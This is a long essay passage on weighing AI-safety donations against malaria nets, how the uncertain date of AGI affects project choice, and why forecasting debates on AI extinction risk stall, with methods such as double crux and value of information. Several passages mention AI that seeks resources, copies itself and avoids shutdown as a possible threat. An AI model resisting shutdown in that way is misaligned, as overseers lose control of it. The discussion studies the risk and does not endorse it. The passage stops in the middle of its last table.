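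Malaria is also an example of a famous problem with neglected parts. The Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, gives no more than 10% of its malaria money to any one country. Without GiveWell's grant, roughly 16 of Congo's 26 provinces would have had no mass distribution of nets between 2027 and 2029. Similarly, a crowded debate about AI could leave some important job undone, and a newcomer would do better to look for that job than to ask whether AI as a whole is neglected.

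A donation can also replace money that others would have spent. GiveWell worries that providing roughly two thirds of the money for Congo's nets may lead other funders to give less. Similarly, AI donors may pay for safety tests that a company would otherwise have paid for itself. In both cases, the donor should count only the results that wouldn't have happened without her money. This is easier to estimate for nets than for safety tests, because a company's budget is private.

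### Planning when the date is uncertain

The effect of extra effort depends on when AGI arrives, because work finished too late has no value. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that waiting for a clearer date won't help, since the uncertainty will probably last until AGI arrives. He recommends a mix of projects, including some that produce results quickly and others that take years.

He thinks governments, academics and civil society should prepare for an early arrival of AGI more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least ready. Specialists in AI safety already do this, and he suspects they may have gone too far. Their work could suffer if AGI comes later, because by 2035 different companies might lead the field, China might have a strong chip industry of its own, and people who warned of imminent danger might have lost their credibility. He therefore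 advises them to rely less on plans tailored to today's politicians and companies, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

Ord's example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When he began *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, he worried that AGI was too close for such a slow project. He finished it in time, and people now working on these risks tell him it inspired them to start. Founding an organisation or a research field can have an even larger effect, because it grows. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate more, and over 10,000 people have joined.

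These slow projects succeeded, but many others fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Ord's arithmetic doesn't depend on these examples, though. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, in which case a 20% reduction won't change the order. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

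Others accept Ord's broad distribution but still think most specialists should concentrate on early dates. They think work does more good if AI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, the risk will be higher, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like this one. They also expect work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas a project designed for 2040 would not help if AI came in 2029.

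The ranking of two projects depends heavily on how much more good one does than the other in each case. Suppose a slow project does two units of good if AI takes more than five years and none if it comes sooner. A quick project does one unit if AI comes late and three if it comes early. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance of an early arrival, the slow project is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units and the quick one is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The quick project becomes better only if it does more than four units of good in the early case.

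A change in the forecast can do the same. If METR's November findings tripled the odds of an early arrival, the chance would rise from the 20% Ord published in March to about 43%. The quick project would then be worth about 1.9 units and the slow one about 1.1. Ord's book would keep 57% of its value, so an author might drop it for a good alternative but could reasonably carry on without one.

Even then, it wouldn't follow that everybody should do quick projects. The best ones can use only a limited number of people, and people in the field differ in what they can do. Finishing is probably the best option for a final-year doctoral student, while an experienced official might change jobs next month. A large funder can support both quick and slow projects, and can move money back towards slow ones if AI research still depends on people in 2028.

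## Why the debates stall

New evidence can change a forecast within days, as METR's report on Anthropic did in November 2026. Argument usually changes forecasts much less. In 2023 a group of forecasters who disagreed about AI risk spent two months explaining their reasons to one another, and most of their forecasts hardly moved. In 2025 a search by both sides found no strong disagreements between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* about the next few years, but the two papers still disagreed wildly about what would happen after that.

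### Two months of argument between forecasters

The 2023 project followed a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

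Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another reader saw no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

The Forecasting Research Institute answered these complaints with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why, or who is right. It ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg and colleagues published a version of the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other 11 participants were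 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

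The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. Most of the other discussion took place on a forum, where moderators stepped in if it became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

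| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but much of that was probably not due to persuasion. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them citing the policy response. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic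 AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that the two sides misunderstood each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that most arguments for AI risk are theoretical. Sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being shut down.

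The lists differed on one point. Many more sceptics than concerned participants thought a good reason for concern was that people should be very careful with anything that might be extremely dangerous, even if the danger is unlikely. Concerned participants may have needed that argument less because they didn't think the danger was unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding explains the gap. A person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But a gap this large is hard to explain by people not having heard the arguments.

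The concerned participants and the sceptics expected different things in the next few years. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But finding out who was right would leave most of their disagreement about 2100 unresolved. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might matter more, and collected forecasts on the best of them. Even the answer to one of the strongest questions, whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap.

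Debates stall partly because a very confident person can't expect to learn much from any single question, however well chosen. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now says 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If she thinks that change is more likely, she should raise her estimate now.

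Participants also disagreed about what very fast economic growth would imply about the risk from AI. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, several times faster than it does now, and the median sceptic gave a 2% chance. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would suggest higher risk, eight thought it would suggest lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI would have to be extremely powerful to cause such growth, while others reasoned that people would have to be controlling it well. Concerned participants and sceptics took both sides of this argument, so agreeing about growth wouldn't bring the two groups much closer to agreeing about the risk.

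The groups agreed more when they looked further ahead and counted more kinds of harm. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When at least one bad outcome happens | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
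| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up. More importantly, the two groups had different disasters in mind. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. For people misusing AI in ways that made life much worse, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%. The groups therefore agree that AI could go badly wrong at some point, but they disagree about how it would happen and about the timing, which matters a great deal to anyone ranking near-term issues.

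Several sceptics found their own low forecasts alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. This suggests that the two sides disagree less about whether governments should act than their forecasts imply. They still disagree about donations, because a project that is a better use of money than malaria nets at a 20% risk can easily be a worse one at 0.12%.

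The last explanation was that the groups disagree about much more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants were more willing to follow an argument through several steps to an unfamiliar conclusion.

The two groups also disagreed about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics argued that extinction requires a long series of events, any of which might not happen. One concerned participant made the same argument about survival. If extinction requires six events, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is under 2%. If survival requires six safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance, the probability of disaster is 47%. Both calculations are correct, but the default outcome is survival in the first and disaster in the second. People who disagree about the default can't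 resolve that disagreement by checking each other's arithmetic.

The groups also differed on how much a theoretical solution to alignment would change their forecasts. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 somebody would find one that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 2%, while the median sceptic would not change his forecast. However, a panel of experts picked by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, so some sceptics may have distrusted the panel more than the theory.

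### How far the 2023 results can be trusted

This is the most careful study of the deadlock, but it covers only 22 people. The researchers chose them partly because they disagreed strongly and partly because they seemed easy to work with. The study did not include people with moderate views, who might have been easier to persuade, or anyone too hostile to talk to the other side. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

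The participants were judging the AI of early 2023, before companies had systems that could work for hours without help. Sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and there have been some since, including the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The same people might give different answers today. Superforecasters have a good record, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions about the next two years, and nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

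Small changes of mind may also be normal in this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) asked scholars in various fields who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

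That sort of progress is harder with AGI, because opponents can't run an experiment now to test their predictions about 2100. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* acknowledges that the 29 scholars it surveyed had all completed their projects, so it leaves out collaborations that broke down. The true rate of changed minds could well be lower.

### Agreement about the next few years

In July 2025 Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an article from his conversations with both sides, and Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November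 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The six thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world early that year would look much as it did in 2025. They didn't expect AI to discover new science independently by then, a prediction that this year's results in mathematics have begun to test. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely" that strong AGI wouldn't arrive before 2029, because its authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

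Much of this agreement is about what could happen. Two people can both call an event possible while one gives it a 10% chance and the other 60%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for probabilities and found large disagreements about events before 2030, though they asked different people, two years before the workshop. If the workshop participants had given numbers on every question, their answers might have shown more disagreement.

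Even if the next few years went exactly as one side predicts, that would do little to settle the debate, because both sides expect much the same thing until AI can do AI research by itself. Only then would they find out whether progress speeds up dramatically or stays gradual.

Two forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth can be so similar for the first few years that the data can't show which is right, and then diverge quickly. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year. One person expects that contribution to double every year, and another expects it to rise by 0.1 points a year. Both predict 0.2 points next year. The year after, they predict 0.4 and 0.3, a difference too small to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. Seven years from now, they predict 12.8 and 0.8.

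The two sides also interpret the results they both predict differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think current benchmarks measure real work badly, so even if AI beat every one of them, they could still expect people to outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that high scores overstate AI's usefulness, but treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. When AI passes those tests, as both sides predict, neither will have a reason to concede.

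Readers also can't compare the two sides' long-range forecasts, because only one side offers them. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say the *AI 2027* team keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. They decline to answer because they think it depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do, and they compare the task to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Declining may be wise, but it leaves the other side without a rival prediction to test.

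### The policies both sides support

The authors agreed much more easily about what to do now:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, which nobody has solved. Everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if it is.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
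- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test systems during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers more strongly, and independent researchers should be able to study AI safety without fear of legal trouble.
- Governments should hire people who can evaluate AI models, follow how AI is spreading and organise defences that companies can't provide alone.
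- Governments and others should help useful AI products spread through the economy, without forcing AI into everything as fast as possible.
- Governments should watch for a company using AI to improve its own AI rapidly in secret. Information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents should reach the public quickly.

The two sides support some of these policies for different reasons. They still disagree, for example, about whether other controls can work on superhuman AI if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also think people might eventually hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe. The two sides could therefore stop agreeing on a shared policy just as AI gets much stronger.

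For the next few years, though, the list is more useful than another argument about 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the easier policies to be very hard to implement, and they see little hope for more radical ones if governments can't manage the easier ones. But like the staff letter of 2026, the list doesn't compare AI with other causes.

### Worldviews that seem obvious from inside

Narayanan and Kapoor think the deadlock comes from rival worldviews. They describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and perhaps values that reinforce one another. They call their own thesis almost tautological and accept that people with the opposite view may feel the same about theirs. Anyone who thinks their position is common sense will think a critic has missed something basic.

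Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", felt that Scott Alexander's reply mostly talked past them. For example, recursive self-improvement is a crux for him but not for them. They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They say moderated conversations, of which they had joined eight to ten in a year, have worked better because both people can respond immediately and ask stupid questions, knowing that someone will edit the recording before publication.

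This is an honest explanation from people who have had the argument many times, but they are on one side of it, and the explanation gives them a reason not to answer some strong objections. The 2023 project is a partial test of the explanation. Its participants could explain the other group's case quite well but did not change their views, so understanding a rival worldview better may make a debate more pleasant without making it shorter.

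The evidence is firmer that different news would change each side's forecasts. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technology and AI that seeks power. For example, an official war between major powers lasting at least a year would raise the median concerned forecast to 40%, but the median sceptic's only to 0.2%. The study had so few participants that chance could have changed the exact order of many questions. The broader pattern still helps explain why these debates are so frustrating, since one person can give an excellent answer to the question that worries her most and find that her opponent never cared about it.

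### Definitions, loyalty and motive

Shifting definitions waste time. Agreement in the *Asterisk* article depended on first settling what "strong AGI" meant, because different uses of the term had caused substantial confusion. Even with that definition, Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. They don't think a company could build it in a laboratory and then release it, because the system would first have to learn from the real world. Someone who asks them about a finished AGI in a data centre is therefore asking about something they think can't happen.

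Poor wording also spoiled some questions in the 2023 project. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and survival. But when the researchers asked whether scientists would publish examples of this, one participant called her own forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who was judging.

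However, definitions can't be the main reason the 2023 groups disagreed. Everyone was forecasting the same strictly defined catastrophe, and the groups' medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Clearer terms would remove some false disagreements, but they probably wouldn't resolve this one.

Group loyalty is harder to judge. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One explained that if these researchers couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. The sceptics would give much more weight to superforecasters. If the median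 superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1%.

This is good evidence that people trust their own side's experts, but it doesn't show that they do so out of loyalty. A sceptic might follow other superforecasters because he wants to fit in, or because he thinks such careful people must have learned something important if they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely, but they couldn't separate the two.

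Either way, such selective trust can keep a disagreement going. If each group had given the other's median as much weight as its own, both would have ended up at about 10%. Hardly anyone came close to this, so most participants evidently didn't regard the other group as equally good judges of this question. They might have had good reasons, since a superforecaster may know little about machine learning, and an alignment researcher may never have tested her judgement against a long list of past forecasts.

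Explanations based on personality and motive remain conjecture. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the sceptics' punctuality wouldn't show whose forecasts were better.

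The institute also raises the possibility that people reason towards conclusions they already want, which psychologists have studied in other settings. This could happen on either side. Someone who has built a career on AI safety might find it painful to decide that the risk is tiny, and a forecaster known for resisting dramatic predictions might be embarrassed to make one. Either explanation could be true of particular people, but neither project tested for this bias, and a debater who accuses the other side of it can expect the same accusation in return.

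## Methods for finding the points that would change minds

Two people can ask what would change each other's minds even if they disagree about each other's motives. Careful ways of asking range from an evening's conversation to a panel of forecasters and some arithmetic.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning, developed double crux, a technique for two people who disagree. Each person looks for her own cruxes, the reasons that would change her mind if they turned out to be false, rather than attacking the other's reasons as in an ordinary argument. The pair then try to find a crux that they share but disagree about.

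1. They state the disagreement as a choice that somebody could actually make.
2. Each person lists the beliefs behind her choice.
3. She asks of each belief, "If I found out I was wrong about this, would I choose differently?"
4. They compare the beliefs that pass this test and look for a shared one.
5. They drop the original argument and work out how to check the shared belief.

Suppose Maya and Daniel each have $10,000 to give away. Maya wants to fund AI safety and expects AGI by 2032. Daniel wants to buy bed nets and expects AGI around 2060. They start with the date because they always argue about it.

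"If I convinced you it was 2032," Maya asks, "would you give to AI safety?" Daniel admits that he wouldn't. "I'd be more frightened, but I still don't see what my $10,000 would do." The date is therefore not a crux for him. He says he would switch if he knew of a good group that could do something with his money that it couldn't do otherwise. Maya then considers the reverse, and says that if she learned the safety groups already had more money than they could spend, she would buy nets this year.

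Maya and Daniel's double crux is whether another $10,000 would let a good safety group do more. They can ask three groups what is holding up their projects. If all three have money but can't find staff, Maya buys nets. If one has a researcher ready to start but no money for his salary, Daniel helps pay it. Their estimates of when AGI will arrive still differ by almost 30 years, but the difference no longer affects what either of them does this year.

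These points are often harder to find in real conversations. Many people hold a view for ten modest reasons, and losing any one of them changes little. People also tend to name the reason that sounds best. Daniel might get exactly the evidence he asked for and still want to buy nets, because of another reason he hadn't noticed or mentioned. Someone who is afraid of losing the argument won't point out where her own case is weakest.

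A crux that works for one pair may also be useless to another. In the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, Rosenberg and colleagues moderated about 35 one-hour calls in which opponents looked for cruxes. They later worked out which question would most narrow the gap within each of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. One question was best for 49 pairs, but the best questions for the other 72 covered 20 topics. So Maya and Daniel are right to look for their own crux instead of borrowing one from a famous debate.

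### Crux lists and argument maps

People may miss a crux because the question never occurred to them. *The Crux List*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects questions that could change someone's estimate of the chance that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results. He chose questions on which he is very unsure or has met strong disagreement. He had hoped to end up with a few central questions but couldn't. He concludes that "there is no compact central disagreement" and that there are instead many disagreements that affect one another, with different people concentrating on different ones.

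Mowshowitz's list of questions ranges from whether intelligence gives much of an advantage to how long governments would be willing to shut down the internet to stop a runaway AI. He doesn't recommend reading it straight through. Two people could each mark the ten questions whose answers matter most to them, then compare their choices. He also warns that many of the questions are about how likely an event is under certain conditions, and that people often come up with such questions by working backwards from an outcome they hope for. Someone who wants to understand a scenario should usually ask what would happen in it instead.

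An argument map shows how the questions depend on one another, which a list doesn't. It draws each claim as a box, with arrows to the claims it supports. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, run by a group of AI safety researchers, built such a map in software. It covers the main hypotheses behind the case for AI risk, and the researchers wanted people to be able to enter their own probabilities and see how the conclusion changed.

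Even a small argument map can be useful. The 80,000 Hours argument about power-seeking AI has four claims, and giving each a 70% chance produces a 24% risk of catastrophe. A reader who halves her confidence in one claim gets 12%, and a reader who lowers all four to 60% gets 13%. Although their estimates are nearly equal, a good argument about a single claim could return the first reader to 24% but not the second.

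Whoever draws a map decides what leads to what, a weakness that lists avoid. A sceptic who thinks disaster needs a long chain of failures would draw a different map from a worrier who thinks survival needs a long chain of successes, and neither could properly enter her view in the other's. Mowshowitz's list and the risk map also both concern how dangerous AI is, so neither would have led Maya and Daniel to ask what a safety group can do with $10,000.

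### How much one answer would change a forecast

Forecasters rank possible cruxes by how much they expect learning the answer to each to change someone's forecast. An alarming event is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, because its absence would barely change anyone's forecast. For instance, the 2023 sceptics would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large and escalating disasters by 2030, but they gave that only about a 0.2% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and distinguish them from cruxes.

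Their measure for a single person is the **value of information**. Suppose *p* is her forecast of catastrophe now, and *q* is what it would become once she knew whether the crux had occurred. The distance between the two is

**distance = *q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))**

and the value of information is the average distance she expects to move:

**value of information = chance the crux occurs × distance if it does + chance it doesn't × distance if it doesn't**

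Statisticians call this distance the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much she expects the answer to improve her score under a rule that rewards forecasters for putting high probabilities on what happens. Because it uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than its size in percentage points would suggest, which suits a debate where many forecasts are very low probabilities.

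Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with two invented forecasters, each considering her own best crux. The calculations below use logarithms to base 10.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux occurs | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it occurs | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |
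| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible value | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the highest possible | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The averages match the starting forecasts, as a consistent forecaster's must. This check catches a lot of careless answers.

The maximum value is what a forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In absolute terms, the concerned forecaster learns more than five times as much from her crux as the sceptic does, but she was also much less certain to begin with. The sceptic's crux yields a larger share of the maximum. These shares are typical of the real participants, whose own best questions reached a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

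A large change in belief doesn't always change what someone does. In the earlier comparison, where $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk from AI, AI work saves as many lives as bed nets when the risk is about 3%. The concerned forecaster's estimate stays above 3% whether it falls to 6.2% or rises to 29.7%, so resolving her crux wouldn't change which cause she gives to. The sceptic's estimate starts below 3% and could rise to 3.37%. The sceptic's crux is therefore more useful for choosing between causes, although its value of information is lower.

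### How much one answer would narrow a gap

The **value of discrimination** measures how much an answer would bring two people together. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, then

**disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* ÷ odds of *b*)**

**value of discrimination = disagreement now − average disagreement once they know the answer**

Disagreement is measured as the distance from one forecast to the other plus the distance back. The two people usually give the crux different chances, so the average uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. The odds of a 20% forecast, for example, are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A positive result means they can expect to disagree less, and a negative one means more.

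The best shared crux in the 2023 study was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in real conditions. Evidence from 2026 is already relevant to this question. The researchers illustrate the crux's effect with a pair of participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
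|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | compromise: 22.2% |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

On the logarithmic measure, the disagreement between Blake and Yael falls from 0.493 to an average of 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate this as a 5.35% reduction and apply it to the 22.7-point gap to get 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps instead gives about 21.7. By either method, the best question that 22 people could find in two months would narrow the gap by about one percentage point on average.

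A finding of danger would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap between them narrows on average only because such a finding is unlikely and each year without one would reassure Yael.

The narrowing also depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If Blake had shared Yael's 31.5%, the average gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. With any crux, if two people give the event the same chance, neither forecast should move on average, so the average gap can't shrink. They should therefore look for an event that would lead them to similar forecasts but that one considers much more likely than the other does. In an invented example from the study, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth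 a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Waiting until 2030 would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

People can also bet on such differences. Going by the medians, the concerned group expected the sceptics to learn about 120 times as much from the evaluator's finding as the sceptics themselves expected to learn.

Learning the answers to some questions would increase disagreement. The worst question in the study was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For a typical pair of a concerned person and a sceptic, the answer would increase disagreement by about 10%, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the concerned person would then become more worried while the sceptic would ignore it.

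### Why growth and new abilities told forecasters little

The median participant in each group would have learned nothing about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, even though people who argue about AI often point to the economy. More than half of each group saw little connection between such growth and catastrophe. Some thought it could happen without AI, as it did in the late 1990s. Others thought it could be good or bad news, like the much faster growth discussed earlier.

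Many new abilities scored no better. Both groups already thought AI would probably pass the study's coding test by 2030, so a pass would hardly have surprised them. For AI that solves new mathematical problems, the median sceptic's value of information was zero and the median concerned participant's was 0.3% of the maximum. The groups disagreed mainly about whether very capable AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it, and a new proof is little evidence about either. An ability scored better when it suggested that AI might be improving itself. The second-best shared crux was a 100-fold fall, within a month, in the computing power needed for the best results in a major field of AI.

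These scores are rough because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions, and when the researchers redrew their small samples at random, much of the sceptics' ranking turned out to be noise. The wording of a conditional question can also mislead people. If a government requires safety tests, the tests may reduce the risk, but the law may have passed because something frightening happened. A forecaster has to decide whether to consider only the law's effects or also the circumstances in which it passed. Most participants seem to have considered both. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory test that meets the definition on a technicality.

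Researchers also can't simply add up the scores. Twenty questions worth 5% each won't resolve a whole disagreement, because many of the events they cover would tend to happen together. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these correlations among the problems it has yet to solve.

### Conditional trees

Better interviews might produce better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) tested a method in which an expert builds a chain of warning signs. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. The expert first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked which event, with at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030, would raise that probability most. Next, the interviewer asked the expert to suppose that event had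 happened and to name the next such sign by 2050, and then another by 2070.

Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters spent a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the few the researchers kept. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

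| Question | Where it came from | Average share of the highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
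| AI passes the Turing test, as defined in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Revenue also ranked near the top, which suggests that some economic measures are better cruxes than national growth.

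The best question is whether AI will kill many people and governments will fail to react. If only the deaths occurred, a sceptic could still hope that governments would react, as they have after other disasters. If governments also failed to react, he would lose two reasons not to worry.

The comparison is biased towards the interviews, because the same eight people had helped pick most of the questions they later rated, whereas the questions from the sites were chosen by popularity. It is therefore evidence for interviewing and filtering together. The filter was also unreliable. When other experts rated the 2030 questions, one that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half came second. Some high averages depended on one person's rating. McCaslin and colleagues add that their interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events that were too unlikely to be useful.

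The method's main drawback is the labour it requires. AI may help. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. This reduces the work of writing questions, but people still have to say which answers would change their minds. Anyone can practise on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that includes the extinction question, four of the best indicators and four conditional questions that link them to it.

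### Telling a value crux from an empirical one

None of these scores will help two people who disagree about what matters. They can test whether they do by each accepting all of the other's forecasts for the sake of argument, including the date of AGI, the size of the risk and how much a donation would reduce it. The crux is empirical if this changes their conclusions, and a difference in values if it doesn't.

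A donor might put the risk at 0.12% and think a person dying now matters ten times as much as a possible future victim of AI. With the figures used earlier, AI work would then be 1/250 as good as bed nets by her estimate. Her opponent might put the risk at 20% and count all living people equally.

| What she grants her opponent | AI work compared with nets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/250 as good |
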